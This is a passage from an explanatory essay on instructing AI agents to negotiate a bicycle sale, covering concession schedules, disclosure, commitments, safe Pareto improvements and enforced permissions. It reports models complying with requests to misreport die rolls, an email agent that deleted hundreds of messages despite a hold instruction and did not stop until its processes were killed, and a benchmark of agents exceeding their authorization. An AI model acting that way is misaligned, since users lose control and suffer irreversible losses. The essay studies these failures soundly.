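| 30 | $380 | $360 | $343 |
| 45 | $355 | $340 | $331 |
| 60 | $320 | $320 | $320 |

The agent can use the same schedule to decide when to accept. It accepts the first offer that is at least as high as the price it would otherwise ask for next.

For the flight, Ana would set T to six hours and the floor to $340. With β at 0.5, the agent still asks for $385 after three hours and about $358 after five. A buyer who offers $350 at take-off and never raises it waits about five and a half hours for the agent to accept. Even with β at 2, he waits more than four hours, and he may well have bought another bicycle by then. If Ana thinks buyers lose interest after an hour, she should start a separate one-hour clock for each of them.

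The formula's price doesn't depend on what the buyer does, so it is the same whether he has just raised his offer by $40 or threatened to leave. It also ends at the floor, so a buyer who recognises the pattern can wait. An interface could hide β and let Ana choose between "hold out", "steady" and "sell quickly", showing the price the agent would ask at each hour, which is much easier to judge than an exponent.

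Refusing to concede at all is risky. Liu tested simple rule-based agents against a scripted counterparty that walks away after repeated unrealistic demands. In 97% of scenarios, it walked away from an agent that never conceded. To succeed, an agent had to get an acceptable deal if one existed, without breaking its instructions or revealing secrets. The size of the concessions mattered little, as an agent that conceded in steps of 10% succeeded in only 15% of scenarios and one that conceded in steps of 30% succeeded in 13%. A more careful agent succeeded in 92%. Unlike those two, it shared useful evidence and appealed to a higher level when the other side claimed an offer was final.

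### What the buyer may learn

In Liu's scenarios, the counterparty's best price rises when the agent shows evidence that the counterparty recognises, such as a receipt in a refund dispute. Ana's repair receipt could therefore help her more than a well-chosen β. A disclosure rule should list what to share as well as what to keep private.

Revealing the user's minimum does the most harm. Liu measured surplus on a scale from 0, a deal exactly at the user's minimum, to 1, the best result a faithful agent could get. The careful agent averaged 0.70, but its average fell to 0.00 when Liu had it state the minimum in one added sentence. This is a worst case, because Liu had programmed the counterparty to offer exactly the stated minimum and not move from it. Liu notes that language models acting as the counterparty often fail to use such information. Admitting to a deadline, eagerness or a lack of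 alternatives did less harm, but still limited the user to at most half of the possible gain. Ana should keep quiet about her flight, her wish to sell tonight, and the $375 that the agent may accept without asking.

Whether an agent reveals the minimum depends heavily on the model. Among the 17 open-weight models Liu tested with reasoning off or set low, the share of episodes in which the model revealed it ranged from 2% to 80%. Software outside the model can enforce some of these rules, but only after Ana writes them.

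She also has to keep them current. In 30% of Liu's situations, the simulated user raised the minimum partway through. An agent broke its instructions if it then accepted a price below the new minimum, even if that price was above the old one. Ana could easily do the same as the simulated user by texting "actually, not below $350" from the departure gate. The agent can use the expiry line to determine which instruction counts.

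Her request for a friendly but firm agent has some support. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) treats warmth and dominance as separate settings, so an agent can be high on both, and proposes adjusting them in small steps to test theories of negotiation. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a competition in which people wrote prompts for agents that then held more than 180,000 negotiations with each other. Warmer agents did better on every main measure, and dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves. However, because competitors chose their own prompts, those who thought to ask for warmth may also have written better instructions in other ways.

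### Rules, examples, sliders, free text and interviews

Ana wrote her policy mostly as rules, but an interface could collect her wishes in other ways.

| Method | What Ana provides | What the agent has to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rules | "If he offers $350, counter at $375" | Every case that no rule covers |
| Examples | Her answers to a few sample offers | The principle behind her answers |
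| Goal slider | A point between "quick sale" and "best price" | The tactics, the pace and what counts as going too far |
| Free text | "Get a good price, but don't drag it out" | The meaning of "good" and "drag it out", and anything she forgot |
| Interview | Answers to the agent's questions | Anything it did not ask about |

Rules are precise but slow to write. Examples suit people who can recognize a good offer without being able to say why it's good, but they are ambiguous. If Ana accepts $360 from a buyer who can come on Saturday and refuses $350 from one who can come on Thursday, the agent can't tell whether she cared about the $10 or the day. A slider takes a second to set but leaves nearly everything unspecified.

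An interview can bring up things the user would not have thought to mention. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, the company's model Claude interviewed employees about their belongings before agents traded on their behalf. An interviewer could ask Ana questions such as "Would you take $345 tonight from someone who can come on Saturday?" and work out the $20 from her answers. The agent still has to turn her answers into a policy, so she should read the policy before relying on it.

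When users write instructions in free text, the results depend a lot on who writes them. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents that haggled over a used Toyota. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could otherwise pay a dealer $22,000, so the two agents were dividing $4,000. Each participant wrote one prompt for a buyer and one for a seller, and could test them in simulations as often as they liked. The bonus depended only on how much of the $4,000 the agents won, so everyone had the same goal and differences in taste should not have affected the results.

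The agents' deals varied at least as much as those people reached when haggling for themselves, even though the agents ran on the same model. Differences between the prompts explained about 63% of the variation, and the prompt writers' measured characteristics, such as demographics and personality, explained about 17%. The agents had no information about these characteristics, so any influence must have come through the prompts. Better models made little difference.

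Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". It seems to differ from skill at haggling, since *Agentic Interactions* reports that some links between people's characteristics and their results were the reverse of those found when people bargain with each other. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas, gives the gender gap as an example. According to the same notes, the experimenters' example of a bad prompt set only strict boundaries, such as a minimum and maximum price, while their example of a good one described a whole strategy. By that standard, "sell it, but not below $320" is a bad prompt. A form with a line for each item in Ana's policy might help people who would otherwise write little more than that, though the experiment did not test one.

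### Instructions that invite cheating

The form of the instructions can also affect how honest they are. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied this with a die-roll task, a standard test of cheating. Participants saw ten rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so reporting a 6 after rolling a 3 earned three extra cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report for them.

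| Method | How a participant could cheat | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | Enter a higher number | 95% |
| Writing rules | "If the roll is 3, report 6" | about 75% |
| Choosing examples | Train the program on inflated reports | about 50% |
| Setting a goal | Turn a dial away from "maximize accuracy" towards "maximize profit" | 12–16% |

In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were almost the same. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research gives a range for goal setting that covers both studies.

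Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that people turn down dishonest gains partly because they don't want to see themselves, or have others see them, as dishonest. Writing "if the roll is 3, report 6" requires stating the lie, while turning a dial only expresses an interest in profit. The true total of the rolls was 35, out of a possible 60. The program changed randomly chosen rolls until the total reached a target set by the dial, so the participant never had to decide which rolls to falsify.

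This account fits the order of the results, but not every result. Köbis and colleagues had not expected honesty to fall when people wrote explicit rules, since someone writing a dishonest rule states the lie as plainly as someone making a false report. They also asked participants about feelings such as guilt and responsibility, and found no clear pattern in the answers. They therefore infer the moral cost from behaviour.

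The figures are also hard to compare, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. Someone who chose a position at random would have been "honest" 14% of the time, about the same as the actual result. Someone who chose at random among the three sets of examples would have been "honest" 33% of the time. Random choice can't be the whole explanation, because between a third and a half of the people classed as dishonest set the dial all the way to "maximize profit". The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the reported numbers instead of these categories. The dial seems to encourage cheating, but the drop from 75% to about 15% probably exaggerates the effect.

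### When the agent receives a dishonest request

In another study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. The writers judged that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the result for explicit rules. Independent readers judged that 40% did. People did not ask the model to cheat significantly more than they asked the human.

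When told to cheat on every roll, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and human agents in 42%, although the humans earned a bonus for complying. In a second task, where agents reported income and the tax went to the Red Cross, GPT-4 complied in 61% of cases and humans in 26%. Both almost always followed instructions to report honestly.

Köbis and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 and tried to make the models refuse. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on the three newer models. The most effective message was a flat ban on misreporting die rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions. All four models are old by late-2026 standards, so these compliance rates may not apply to an agent Ana would use now. Still, because the specific ban worked better, she has good reason to write "never mention a rival buyer who does not exist" and not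 only "be honest".

In the die-roll task, lying was the only way to earn more than the true total, so "maximize profit" amounted to a request for lies, whereas Ana can get the best price for her bicycle honestly, through patience and good photos. The die-roll task also had tiny stakes, at most 25 cents over ten rolls, and no counterparty to deceive. The temptation to leave the method vague may still carry over to selling a bicycle. Ana would probably never write "invent another buyer", but she might push a slider to "best price" and not ask how the agent got $390.

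Choosing an agent by its results allows the same vagueness. When Köbis and colleagues let people pick an agent after seeing its past die-roll reports, people preferred dishonest agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes a similar pattern in an earlier experiment on sharing money, in which people tended to choose human representatives who gave the least away. An app that advertises higher sale prices may attract customers in the same way.

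### Deciding before the offer arrives

Other experiments suggest that instructing an agent makes people fairer. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018) used the ultimatum game in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented by autonomous agents*. One player proposes how to divide 20 lottery tickets, and if the other refuses, neither gets any. Participants also played a version in which the proposer keeps their share even after a refusal. Some participants played directly, and others programmed an agent beforehand to play exactly as they specified.

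Across the two versions, people who programmed an agent offered 7.2 tickets on average, compared with 6.4 for people who played directly. In a second experiment, participants received an offer of only two or three tickets. Those playing directly accepted 62% of the time, while those programming an agent, who had to specify an answer to every possible offer, accepted 39% of the time. De Melo and colleagues interpret both the higher offers and the more frequent rejection of low offers as greater concern for fairness.

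In a third experiment, some participants used no agent but wrote down in advance how they would answer each possible offer. They accepted 46% of unfair offers, almost the same as people who programmed an agent (45%) and well below people who decided in the moment (60%), which showed that the agent itself did not cause the difference. de Melo and colleagues suggest that planning for every case makes people look for a consistent principle, and that the principle they find is usually a social norm.

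A later experiment by the same researchers had 1,225 volunteers choose between their own interest and the group's in a dilemma about self-driving cars. Volunteers cooperated more when programming their cars than when driving themselves, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies (2019). *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, the paper on the experiment, attributes this to immediate selfish rewards becoming less noticeable. It also found that personal experience affects how people program. Similarly, Mell, Lucas and Gratch found that people's views on which tactics a representative should use can change, often dramatically, after they deal with an artificial agent. Ana might write a harsher policy after an afternoon of insulting offers than she would have that morning.

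Fairness of this kind can leave people worse off. In de Melo and colleagues' fourth experiment, 96 people sold a batch of mobile phones to a buyer who followed a script and never offered more than 160 of the 760 points available. People who negotiated directly reached a deal 44% of the time, compared with 23% for those who trained an agent by answering sample offers. The last demands averaged 484 points in the agent group and 307 in the direct group. Participants who reached no deal got no lottery tickets, so even a bad deal would have been better than none.

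Ana could make the same mistake. She might write "ignore anyone who opens below $300" because such people annoy her. But a buyer who opens at $290 may end up paying $350, and she would probably find that out if she answered him herself. It would help to ask of each refusal in her policy whether she would still want it if the buyer it turned away were the only one all week.

### Fairer or less honest

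Deciding in advance does not consistently make people behave better or worse. The rules in Köbis and colleagues' study and the programs in de Melo and colleagues' experiments both made people specify a response to every case beforehand. Yet people who wrote rules were less honest than people who acted for themselves, while people who programmed agents were more generous. One likely reason is that the experiments measured different things. In the sharing games, participants decided how much another person would get, and planning ahead may have made them think about what that person deserved. In the die-roll task, a lie cost no other participant anything.

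The interface seems to matter more than the timing. Everyone who delegated the die rolls did so in advance, yet honesty was far lower with a dial than with rules, even allowing for the problem with the seven positions. Free text can be as vague as a dial, but it led to about as much cheating as explicit rules. Perhaps people feel more responsible for words they chose themselves than for a setting someone else labelled "maximize profit". The comparison with free text is weak, though, because the participants who wrote it also reported rolls themselves in the same session, which may have kept them more honest.

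Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that let users claim not to know how the machine will interpret their instructions. An app for selling a bicycle, for example, could show a short list of what each slider setting allows. If Ana moved the slider to "best price", she would see that the agent may refuse twice before conceding and may wait up to five hours, but may not invent buyers or deadlines. If she wanted it to invent a buyer, she would have to ask in writing. Nobody in these experiments bargained with a real counterparty who could be lied to, so it is uncertain how much such a list would help.

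The app could also show Ana how the agent would answer a few sample offers before she boards, much as Imas and colleagues let participants try out their prompts. She might see that it would refuse $350 from a buyer who can come on Saturday, because the schedule still sets the price at $398 one hour into the flight. She could then choose a faster pace.

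## Choosing instructions when the other side also uses an agent

Sample offers show Ana how her agent will bargain, but the result also depends on the buyer's instructions to his agent. If his agent can pay up to $400 and concedes quickly, she gains by holding out. But if it can't go above $350, holding out for $360 loses her the sale. The buyer has the same problem, so the two users are already bargaining when they write their instructions.

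### An agent whose hands are tied

In most disputes over price, many deals would be better for both sides than no deal. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) argued that people concede when they believe the other side will not. A negotiator can therefore gain by visibly giving up the freedom to concede.

His example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and the third party is better off accepting, since a sale at $16,000 would leave them with nothing. The bet is harder to undo if the third party is hard to reach.

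Using an agent can make an offer hard to change, as the bet does. Schelling describes a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, and a messenger who has travelled too far for anyone to change his offer in time. The other side has to see the instruction and believe that nobody will change it. The demand also has to be within the other side's limit, or there will be no deal.

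Suppose a buyer would pay up to $400 for Ana's bicycle and wants it tonight. If his agent can verify that Ana's agent cannot accept less than $370 until she lands, he does best to pay $370, even though she would have taken $340. Schelling's buyer makes his claim true, whereas the preference hardening that Pan and colleagues observed was only bluffing.

Like a leaked minimum, a binding floor still reveals the lowest price the agent will accept, so the buyer has no reason to offer more. Ana should therefore show a floor only if she would be content to sell at that price.

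Her flight, which she planned to keep secret, could even help her. Schelling points out that someone known to be out of reach has an advantage, because nobody can contact them to change their mind. But this works only if the buyer also sees the floor. If he hears about the flight but not the floor, he may conclude that she is in a hurry to sell.

### Two floors and $100

Problems arise when both sides do this. Suppose users A and B have to divide $100 through their agents, and each sets a floor of either $30 or $70. If both choose $30, the agents split the money equally. If only one chooses $70, that user gets $70. If both choose $70, the agents cannot agree.

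| | B sets $30 | B sets $70 |
|---|---|---|
| A sets $30 | $50 each | A gets $30, B gets $70 |
| A sets $70 | A gets $70, B gets $30 | Nothing for either |

A's best floor is always the opposite of B's. Against a low floor, $70 is better than $50, and against a high floor, $30 is better than nothing. If neither can see the other's choice and nothing distinguishes them, there is one equilibrium in which both behave alike. Each picks a floor at random, with probabilities that leave the other no reason to prefer either floor. Let p be the probability that B sets the high floor. Then A can expect:

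- from a high floor: 70(1 − p)
- from a low floor: 50(1 − p) + 30p

These are equal, at $42, when p is 0.4. Both users then set the high floor in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of negotiations, and those negotiations fail. Each user would have received $50 if both had set low floors, so the risk of failure costs each of them $8 on average.

Users can end up worse off when failure hurts them less. Suppose each could still get $10 elsewhere after a failed negotiation. The expected value of a high floor becomes 70(1 − p) + 10p, and p rises to 0.5. Now 25% of negotiations fail and each user expects only $40. The $10 makes high floors more tempting, and users lose more from the extra failures than they gain from the $10.

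If A locks in the high floor and shows it before B decides, B's best reply is the low floor, so the agents reach a deal and A gets $70. Visible commitment removes the failures here only because A goes first. Schelling imagines two people bargaining by letter, where an offer binds its writer once signed but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may sign incompatible offers before either letter arrives. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on conflict between AI systems, describes the same danger for AI agents. Two agents could each lock in a demand for 60% of something before either has verified the other's demand. Faster agents shorten the delay, but they also give each user a reason to commit sooner.

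The two sides are rarely equally able to commit. Schelling observes that a party with many other negotiations can refuse a concession because it would have to make the same one to everybody. An airline can give this reason for refusing a refund, but a traveller with only one refund to ask for can't use the same argument. Commitment also varies in degree. Dutta, in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, models it as what a negotiator would lose by retreating from a demand, so one who would lose more is more firmly committed.

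### Instructions that respond to other instructions

Visible instructions can also help users cooperate. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) studied games in which the players hire agents under contracts that everyone knows. They proved that every Pareto-optimal outcome of the original game (one where no player could do better without another doing worse) can become the unique subgame perfect equilibrium of the game with agents. In such an equilibrium, nobody would gain by changing strategy at any stage.

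Visibility can help in the $100 example if both users give their agents this instruction: "If the other agent has this same instruction, split the money equally. Otherwise, accept nothing below $70." Each user then gets $50. If B switches to a low floor, A's agent insists on $70 and B gets $30. If B switches to a high floor, there is no deal and B gets nothing. Neither user gains by switching. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium because each user in effect submits a program that reads the other's program before acting.

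Language models can already play this way. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote Python programs for games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The programs could read their opponents' code before choosing a move, and they analysed that code and adapted to it. Ana's standing policy would be harder to use this way because it is written in ordinary English, and two models could follow the same sentence differently.

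Even perfect visibility doesn't determine how the users split the money. The instruction above would work as well with a split of $65 to $35, because B would still prefer $35 to the $30 from switching. It can support any split that gives each user at least $30. The users no longer risk a failed negotiation between agents, but they may now disagree about which instruction to give the agents. The theorem on observable contracts leaves the same choice open, and it assumes that everyone knows the contracts. A hidden contract may still change how the agent behaves, but the other side cannot respond to terms it has not seen.

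### Improving the outcome without agreeing on the split

A user who expects to win $70 will refuse an equal split, even though it seems an obvious thing to agree on. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that both users may expect to win. Either may also claim to expect a win, regardless of what they believe, to get a better offer.

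Users can avoid this disagreement through a safe Pareto improvement, a joint change to their agents' instructions that leaves no user worse off than before, however the agents would have played. In the main example of *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022), two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each leaves the decision to a commission. If both commissions send troops to claim the desert, the countries go to war. The two parliaments could instead tell the commissions to make their demands without an army and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same strategic choice as before, but a clash no longer leads to war.

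The same idea works for the $100. Suppose A and B let their agents choose the floors, but agree to split the money equally if both agents choose $70. Each agent must still choose its floor as though that outcome paid nothing. If the agents choose as they would have without this rule, three of the four outcomes stay the same, and in the fourth each user gets $50 instead of nothing. If each agent chooses the $70 floor 40% of the time, the rule raises each user's expected payout from $42 to $50. The users can adopt the rule without knowing that percentage or agreeing on whose agent would have won.

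Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the agents. The first is that an agent never picks an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such options does not change how it plays. The second is that agents play games with the same structure in the same way, even if the labels and real consequences differ. The second is more doubtful for a language model, which would have to treat a $50 outcome as worthless while knowing that it isn't. If both agents reasoned that a clash now pays $50, they would choose $70 every time. A user whose agent would otherwise have won $70 would get only $50, so the change would no longer be safe.

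Users have a similar temptation. A could privately tell her agent always to pick $70, since a clash no longer harms her. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore make each instruction visible, binding and conditional on the other side giving a matching one. They also describe cases in which only one side has to change its agent's instructions. In one, a robot's owner commits it not to steal from a shared resource, so the other robot can guard the resource less tightly. The owner also adjusts her robot's goals to keep the structure of the rest of the game the same, because the other side might otherwise worry about doing worse there.

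Even so, a user may have reasons to refuse. For example, the Center on Long-Term Risk says a party may fear that others will demand more once conflict becomes less damaging. This happened in the $100 game when the $10 made failure less bad. One proposed safeguard would require an agent to make the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. The Center also reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material, though it describes this evidence as anecdotal.

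*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) uses renegotiation instead. The agents bargain as usual, and if their choices are incompatible, their programs replace the failure with an outcome that is better for both. According to the Center, this can leave each party at least as well off as if it had conceded completely ($30 in the example). But the guarantee depends on assumptions about what each side believes the other would do if it refused to take part.

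Sauerberg and Oesterheld offer a stranger solution that doesn't require the agents to pretend. The users promise that if both agents choose $70, the users will make the deal anyway and pay the whole $100 to an outside bettor. The users really do get nothing from the split after a clash, so their agents have no reason to change how they play. A bettor who expects a clash 16% of the time would pay up to $16 for this promise. At that price, each user would receive $8 whatever happens, which again brings each user's expected payout to $50. The bettor must have no influence on the agents, and the users must not learn the price before the agents have played, because it could change what they expect of each other. A marketplace that handles thousands of similar sales might set this up, though few people would do so to sell one bicycle.

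When several safe Pareto improvements are available, the users have to choose among them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested different methods on randomly generated games, 50,000 for each of seven sizes. Allowing payments between players made improvements more common and larger, but it also tended to make choosing among them harder, since the players could argue over the payments.

### Giving one's own agent false information

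So far, the users have told their agents the truth about what they want. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, asked when a user would gain by lying to her own agent. They studied agents that play the same game many times and minimise regret, meaning that in the long run they do about as well as if they had always played the best single action in hindsight. Because the agents also learn from each other, a false report to one can change how the other behaves, so honesty may not be the best policy even though each agent is optimising for its user.

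In one example, two firms sell the same product. The price is 1 minus the total quantity they produce, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. Each firm tells its agent a cost, and the agents settle on quantities.

| What the firms tell their agents | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both report the true cost, 1/2 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Only the first firm lies, reporting 3/8 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
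| Both report 2/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

An agent told that its costs are low produces more, which pushes the price down, and the other firm's agent learns to produce less. The first firm gains 12.5% if only it lies, but the second firm then has a reason to lie too. At the equilibrium, both firms report costs of 2/5 and each earns 28% less than if both had been honest.

In another of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, both users do better by lying than by telling the truth. In a class of two-player games with opposed interests, similar to matching pennies, a user can gain if only she lies, but when both choose their reports strategically, at equilibrium they earn exactly what they would have earned by being honest. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and a person bidding directly has no reason to misstate what the item is worth to her. Kolumbus and Nisan report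 that users do have a reason to misstate it when learning agents bid for them repeatedly.

These results apply better to advertisers whose agents meet in thousands of auctions than to Ana, whose agent sells one bicycle and may not learn by minimising regret. She might lie to her agent simply because it cannot leak a minimum it does not know. *Loyal Agents* (2026) observes that the usual training goals of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty do not specify how an agent should protect its user's strategic interests while exchanging the information a task requires. But if Ana says her minimum is $360, the agent will turn down $350 from the only buyer of the evening and misjudge any trade-off that depends on the true figure. An interface could avoid this by asking for both the lowest price she would accept and the price the agent should hold out for at the moment, and giving the model only the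 second.

### Failures of control and of cooperation

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) distinguishes control failures, in which an agent does not act as its user would want, from cooperation failures, in which the agents do badly together even if each serves its own user. When a negotiation between agents fails, a user may therefore be wrong to assume that her agent disobeyed or made a mistake. Both kinds of failure can come from poor alignment, meaning that the parties' preferences differ, or from limited capabilities, meaning that the parties are not good enough at achieving what they want.

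Their example is two self-driving cars that choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to each car and the beach road 2, but each loses 3 if both take the motorway. Whatever the other car does, each does better on the motorway, so both take it and get 3. If one had taken the beach road, their total would have been 8 instead of 6. If a passenger wanted the scenic route all along, her car has also failed to give her control over the route.

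In the $100 game, suppose the agents choose the floors, have exactly the same preferences as their users, and pick the high floor 40% of the time. Neither could do better by changing only its own strategy, so by Sourbut and colleagues' measures each agent is perfectly aligned and perfectly capable. The $8 that each user loses on average results entirely from a failure to cooperate. The researchers measure collective capability as the share of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best achievable result that agents close. Here the gap runs from $42 to $50 per user, so agents that averaged $46 would score 0.5.

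Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss can be very large even when every user has perfect control of her agent. They also ran small random games in which they varied one measure at a time, with the others fixed at 0.9, and users did better as each measure rose. Their model assumes that users delegate completely, and it doesn't focus on how users respond to each other's choice of agent. That response is what drives both floors up to $70. The distinction is still useful to Ana, because giving her agent stricter orders after a cooperation failure may only make the next failure more likely.

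### Showing instructions to the counterparty

An interface could let Ana publish part of her policy to the buyer's agent. A commitment has no effect unless the other side sees it, and the conditional instructions that prevent clashes work only if each side can read the other's instructions. Publishing can also save time: if the buyer needs delivery and Ana's policy allows only collection, both sides can stop immediately.

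The main argument against publishing her instructions is that they contain more than her commitments. A buyer who reads them all learns her minimum, her flight and the $15 she would give up to sell tonight. Publishing also encourages him to publish a demand of his own, and the two can be incompatible.

A harsh demand may also provoke a refusal. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that someone who uses a commitment to impose an unfair deal cannot count on the other side to accept it. De Melo and colleagues found that people were more willing to reject unfair offers when they set their answers in advance, so a counterparty who uses an agent may be especially likely to refuse.

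It makes sense to keep most of the policy private and let the user publish individual items, each with a preview of what the buyer will see. The requirement to pay before collection is a good item to publish because the buyer has to know it anyway. A price floor is worth publishing only if Ana has set it above her real minimum and would accept losing buyers who can't meet it. The buyer also needs some evidence that a published item is genuine, which a signed mandate could provide.

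Some promises need no advance proof because the other side can check afterwards, by watching what happens, whether they were kept. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies such commitments, which include promises not to take a certain action. Ana could promise not to sell to anyone else for the next hour, and the buyer would find out if she broke her promise. But finding out helps him only if she would face some penalty, such as a bad rating on the marketplace.

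### Changing instructions and overriding a commitment

Ana may have good reasons to change her instructions during a negotiation. A second buyer may appear, the first may show that he really can't pay more than $350, or she may have made a typing error. If she can't change her instructions, each of these leads to a lost sale or a bad one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives a more serious warning that commitments by AI systems can remove any means of correction when the stakes are high and can make extortion easier.

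But if the buyer knows that she can lower the floor at any time, he has less reason to meet it. He can tell her agent to ask her, and wait. In the $100 game, users who could change their floors at any time would risk little by setting high ones, because they could always lower them after a clash. Both would probably do so and then wait for the other to give in, which would return the dispute to the people who had delegated it.

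The effect of changing an agent's instructions depends largely on when the user changes them. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* analyses two competing firms whose owners can revise their managers' contracts until the contracts become common knowledge. The contracts keep their strategic value, although many more equilibria become possible, including one that maximises the firms' joint profit. This suggests that an interface should let users edit an instruction freely until they publish it, then lock it until a set time.

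Suppose Ana publishes a floor of $370, locked until noon tomorrow. She lands at midnight, finds an offer of $345 and wants to take it. If the app lets her override the lock, she sells the bicycle for more than her real minimum. She will probably never meet this buyer again, so he can't use what he has learned about her firmness. The case for allowing the override is therefore strong for a single sale.

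It is weaker if the two sides will deal with each other again. Schelling notes that a concession can expose the earlier commitment as a fraud and make the other side doubt the next one. A negotiator who has to retreat therefore needs an excuse the other side will believe. Ana's trade-offs could provide one. If her published floor had been $370 in total value, with weekend collection counting for $20, her agent could keep the commitment and still accept $350 from a buyer who comes on Saturday.

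Overrides also affect other users of the same app. If buyers learn that the app's locks open whenever a seller changes her mind, they will stop trusting any of them, including those of sellers who would have held firm. Schelling imagined institutions that would hold other people's commitments and whose success would depend on a reputation for never renegotiating. An agent provider could play this role, but it would have to refuse its own customers when they most wanted an exception.

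A lock can leave Ana free to stop the agent. Withdrawing the bicycle from sale breaks no promise about the lowest price she will accept, and it lets her leave a negotiation that has gone wrong. The app could therefore keep a stop button available at all times and only prevent her from lowering the floor until the lock ends. It should also tell the buyer that a published floor is not a promise to sell at that price.

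For the bicycle, Ana probably does best with a private floor that she can change. She expects other buyers, the sum is small, and a published floor of $370 could drive away someone who would have paid $360. Locks are more useful when a user faces a firm that can say it treats everyone alike, or when pressure might lead her to accept terms she had ruled out. Even then, the lock has to bind the agent as well as the user, because a published floor isn't a real commitment if the buyer's agent can talk hers into accepting $345.

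## Turning limits into enforced permissions

A buyer's agent might be able to talk Ana's agent into accepting $310 because her $320 minimum is only a sentence in a prompt. A language model receives that sentence along with the buyer's messages, the listing and a record of the agent's past actions, and it produces the next action from all of it. "Never agree to less than $320" makes a sale at $310 unlikely, but nothing checks the result. The model may misread the sentence, give more weight to something the buyer wrote later, or no longer have the sentence in its context. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) points out that agents cannot cleanly separate instructions from data and may not behave the same way twice.

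Ordinary software enforces a permission rule, so the rule does not depend on how the model interprets it. When the agent tries to accept an offer, the software blocks the acceptance if the price is below $320.

### An instruction that disappeared

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost control of OpenClaw, an open-source agent she was using on her email. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that it had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. Yue then connected her real inbox and asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting anyway, and TechBriefly (2026) puts the loss at more than 200 emails.

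The likely cause was the size of the real inbox. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent replaces older text with a shorter version. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that her instruction was lost in this process, called context compaction. She had already tried to prevent this kind of behaviour by deleting every "be proactive" instruction she could find, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

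Yue could not stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. A screenshot described in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* shows her telling the agent that it had stopped only when she killed all its processes. If her earlier commands reached the model as ordinary messages, they relied on the model to comply, as the original instruction had. Killing the processes worked whether or not the model complied.

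OpenClaw offers controls outside the model. The OpenClaw guide claw-stack distinguishes a file describing expected behaviour, which the agent loads as text, from a tool policy, which separate software enforces. The agent cannot use a tool that the policy denies, regardless of what the file contains. But users have to set up these controls. According to OpenClaw's documentation, an agent with a single trusted user can by default run commands on the computer without asking for approval.

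If Yue had blocked the agent's tool for deleting mail, compaction could not have removed the block. But an agent that can run any command might still delete mail another way, such as with a short script, because the block covers only that tool.

### How often agents overstep

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents exceed their instructions when nothing blocks them. They developed 44 real cases of overreach into 286 tasks, and for each task they defined the user's instruction, what counts as finishing, and which actions the instruction did not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. An agent that posts the user's code in a forum reply has overstepped, even if it finds the error.

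The agents worked in a simulated environment where they could either take the authorised route or overstep. A language model played the user. It replied only when the agent contacted it and was instructed to refuse any of the listed actions. Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best configuration to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst.

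| Comparison | Runs with overreach |
|---|---|
| Low reasoning effort / high reasoning effort | 19.3% / 19.1% |
| Overreach would cause direct harm / would not | 17.9% / 20.8% |
| Malicious text urged overreach / ordinary pressure | 17.6% / 23.5% |
| Agent consulted the user before finishing / did not | 14.0% / 21.6% |

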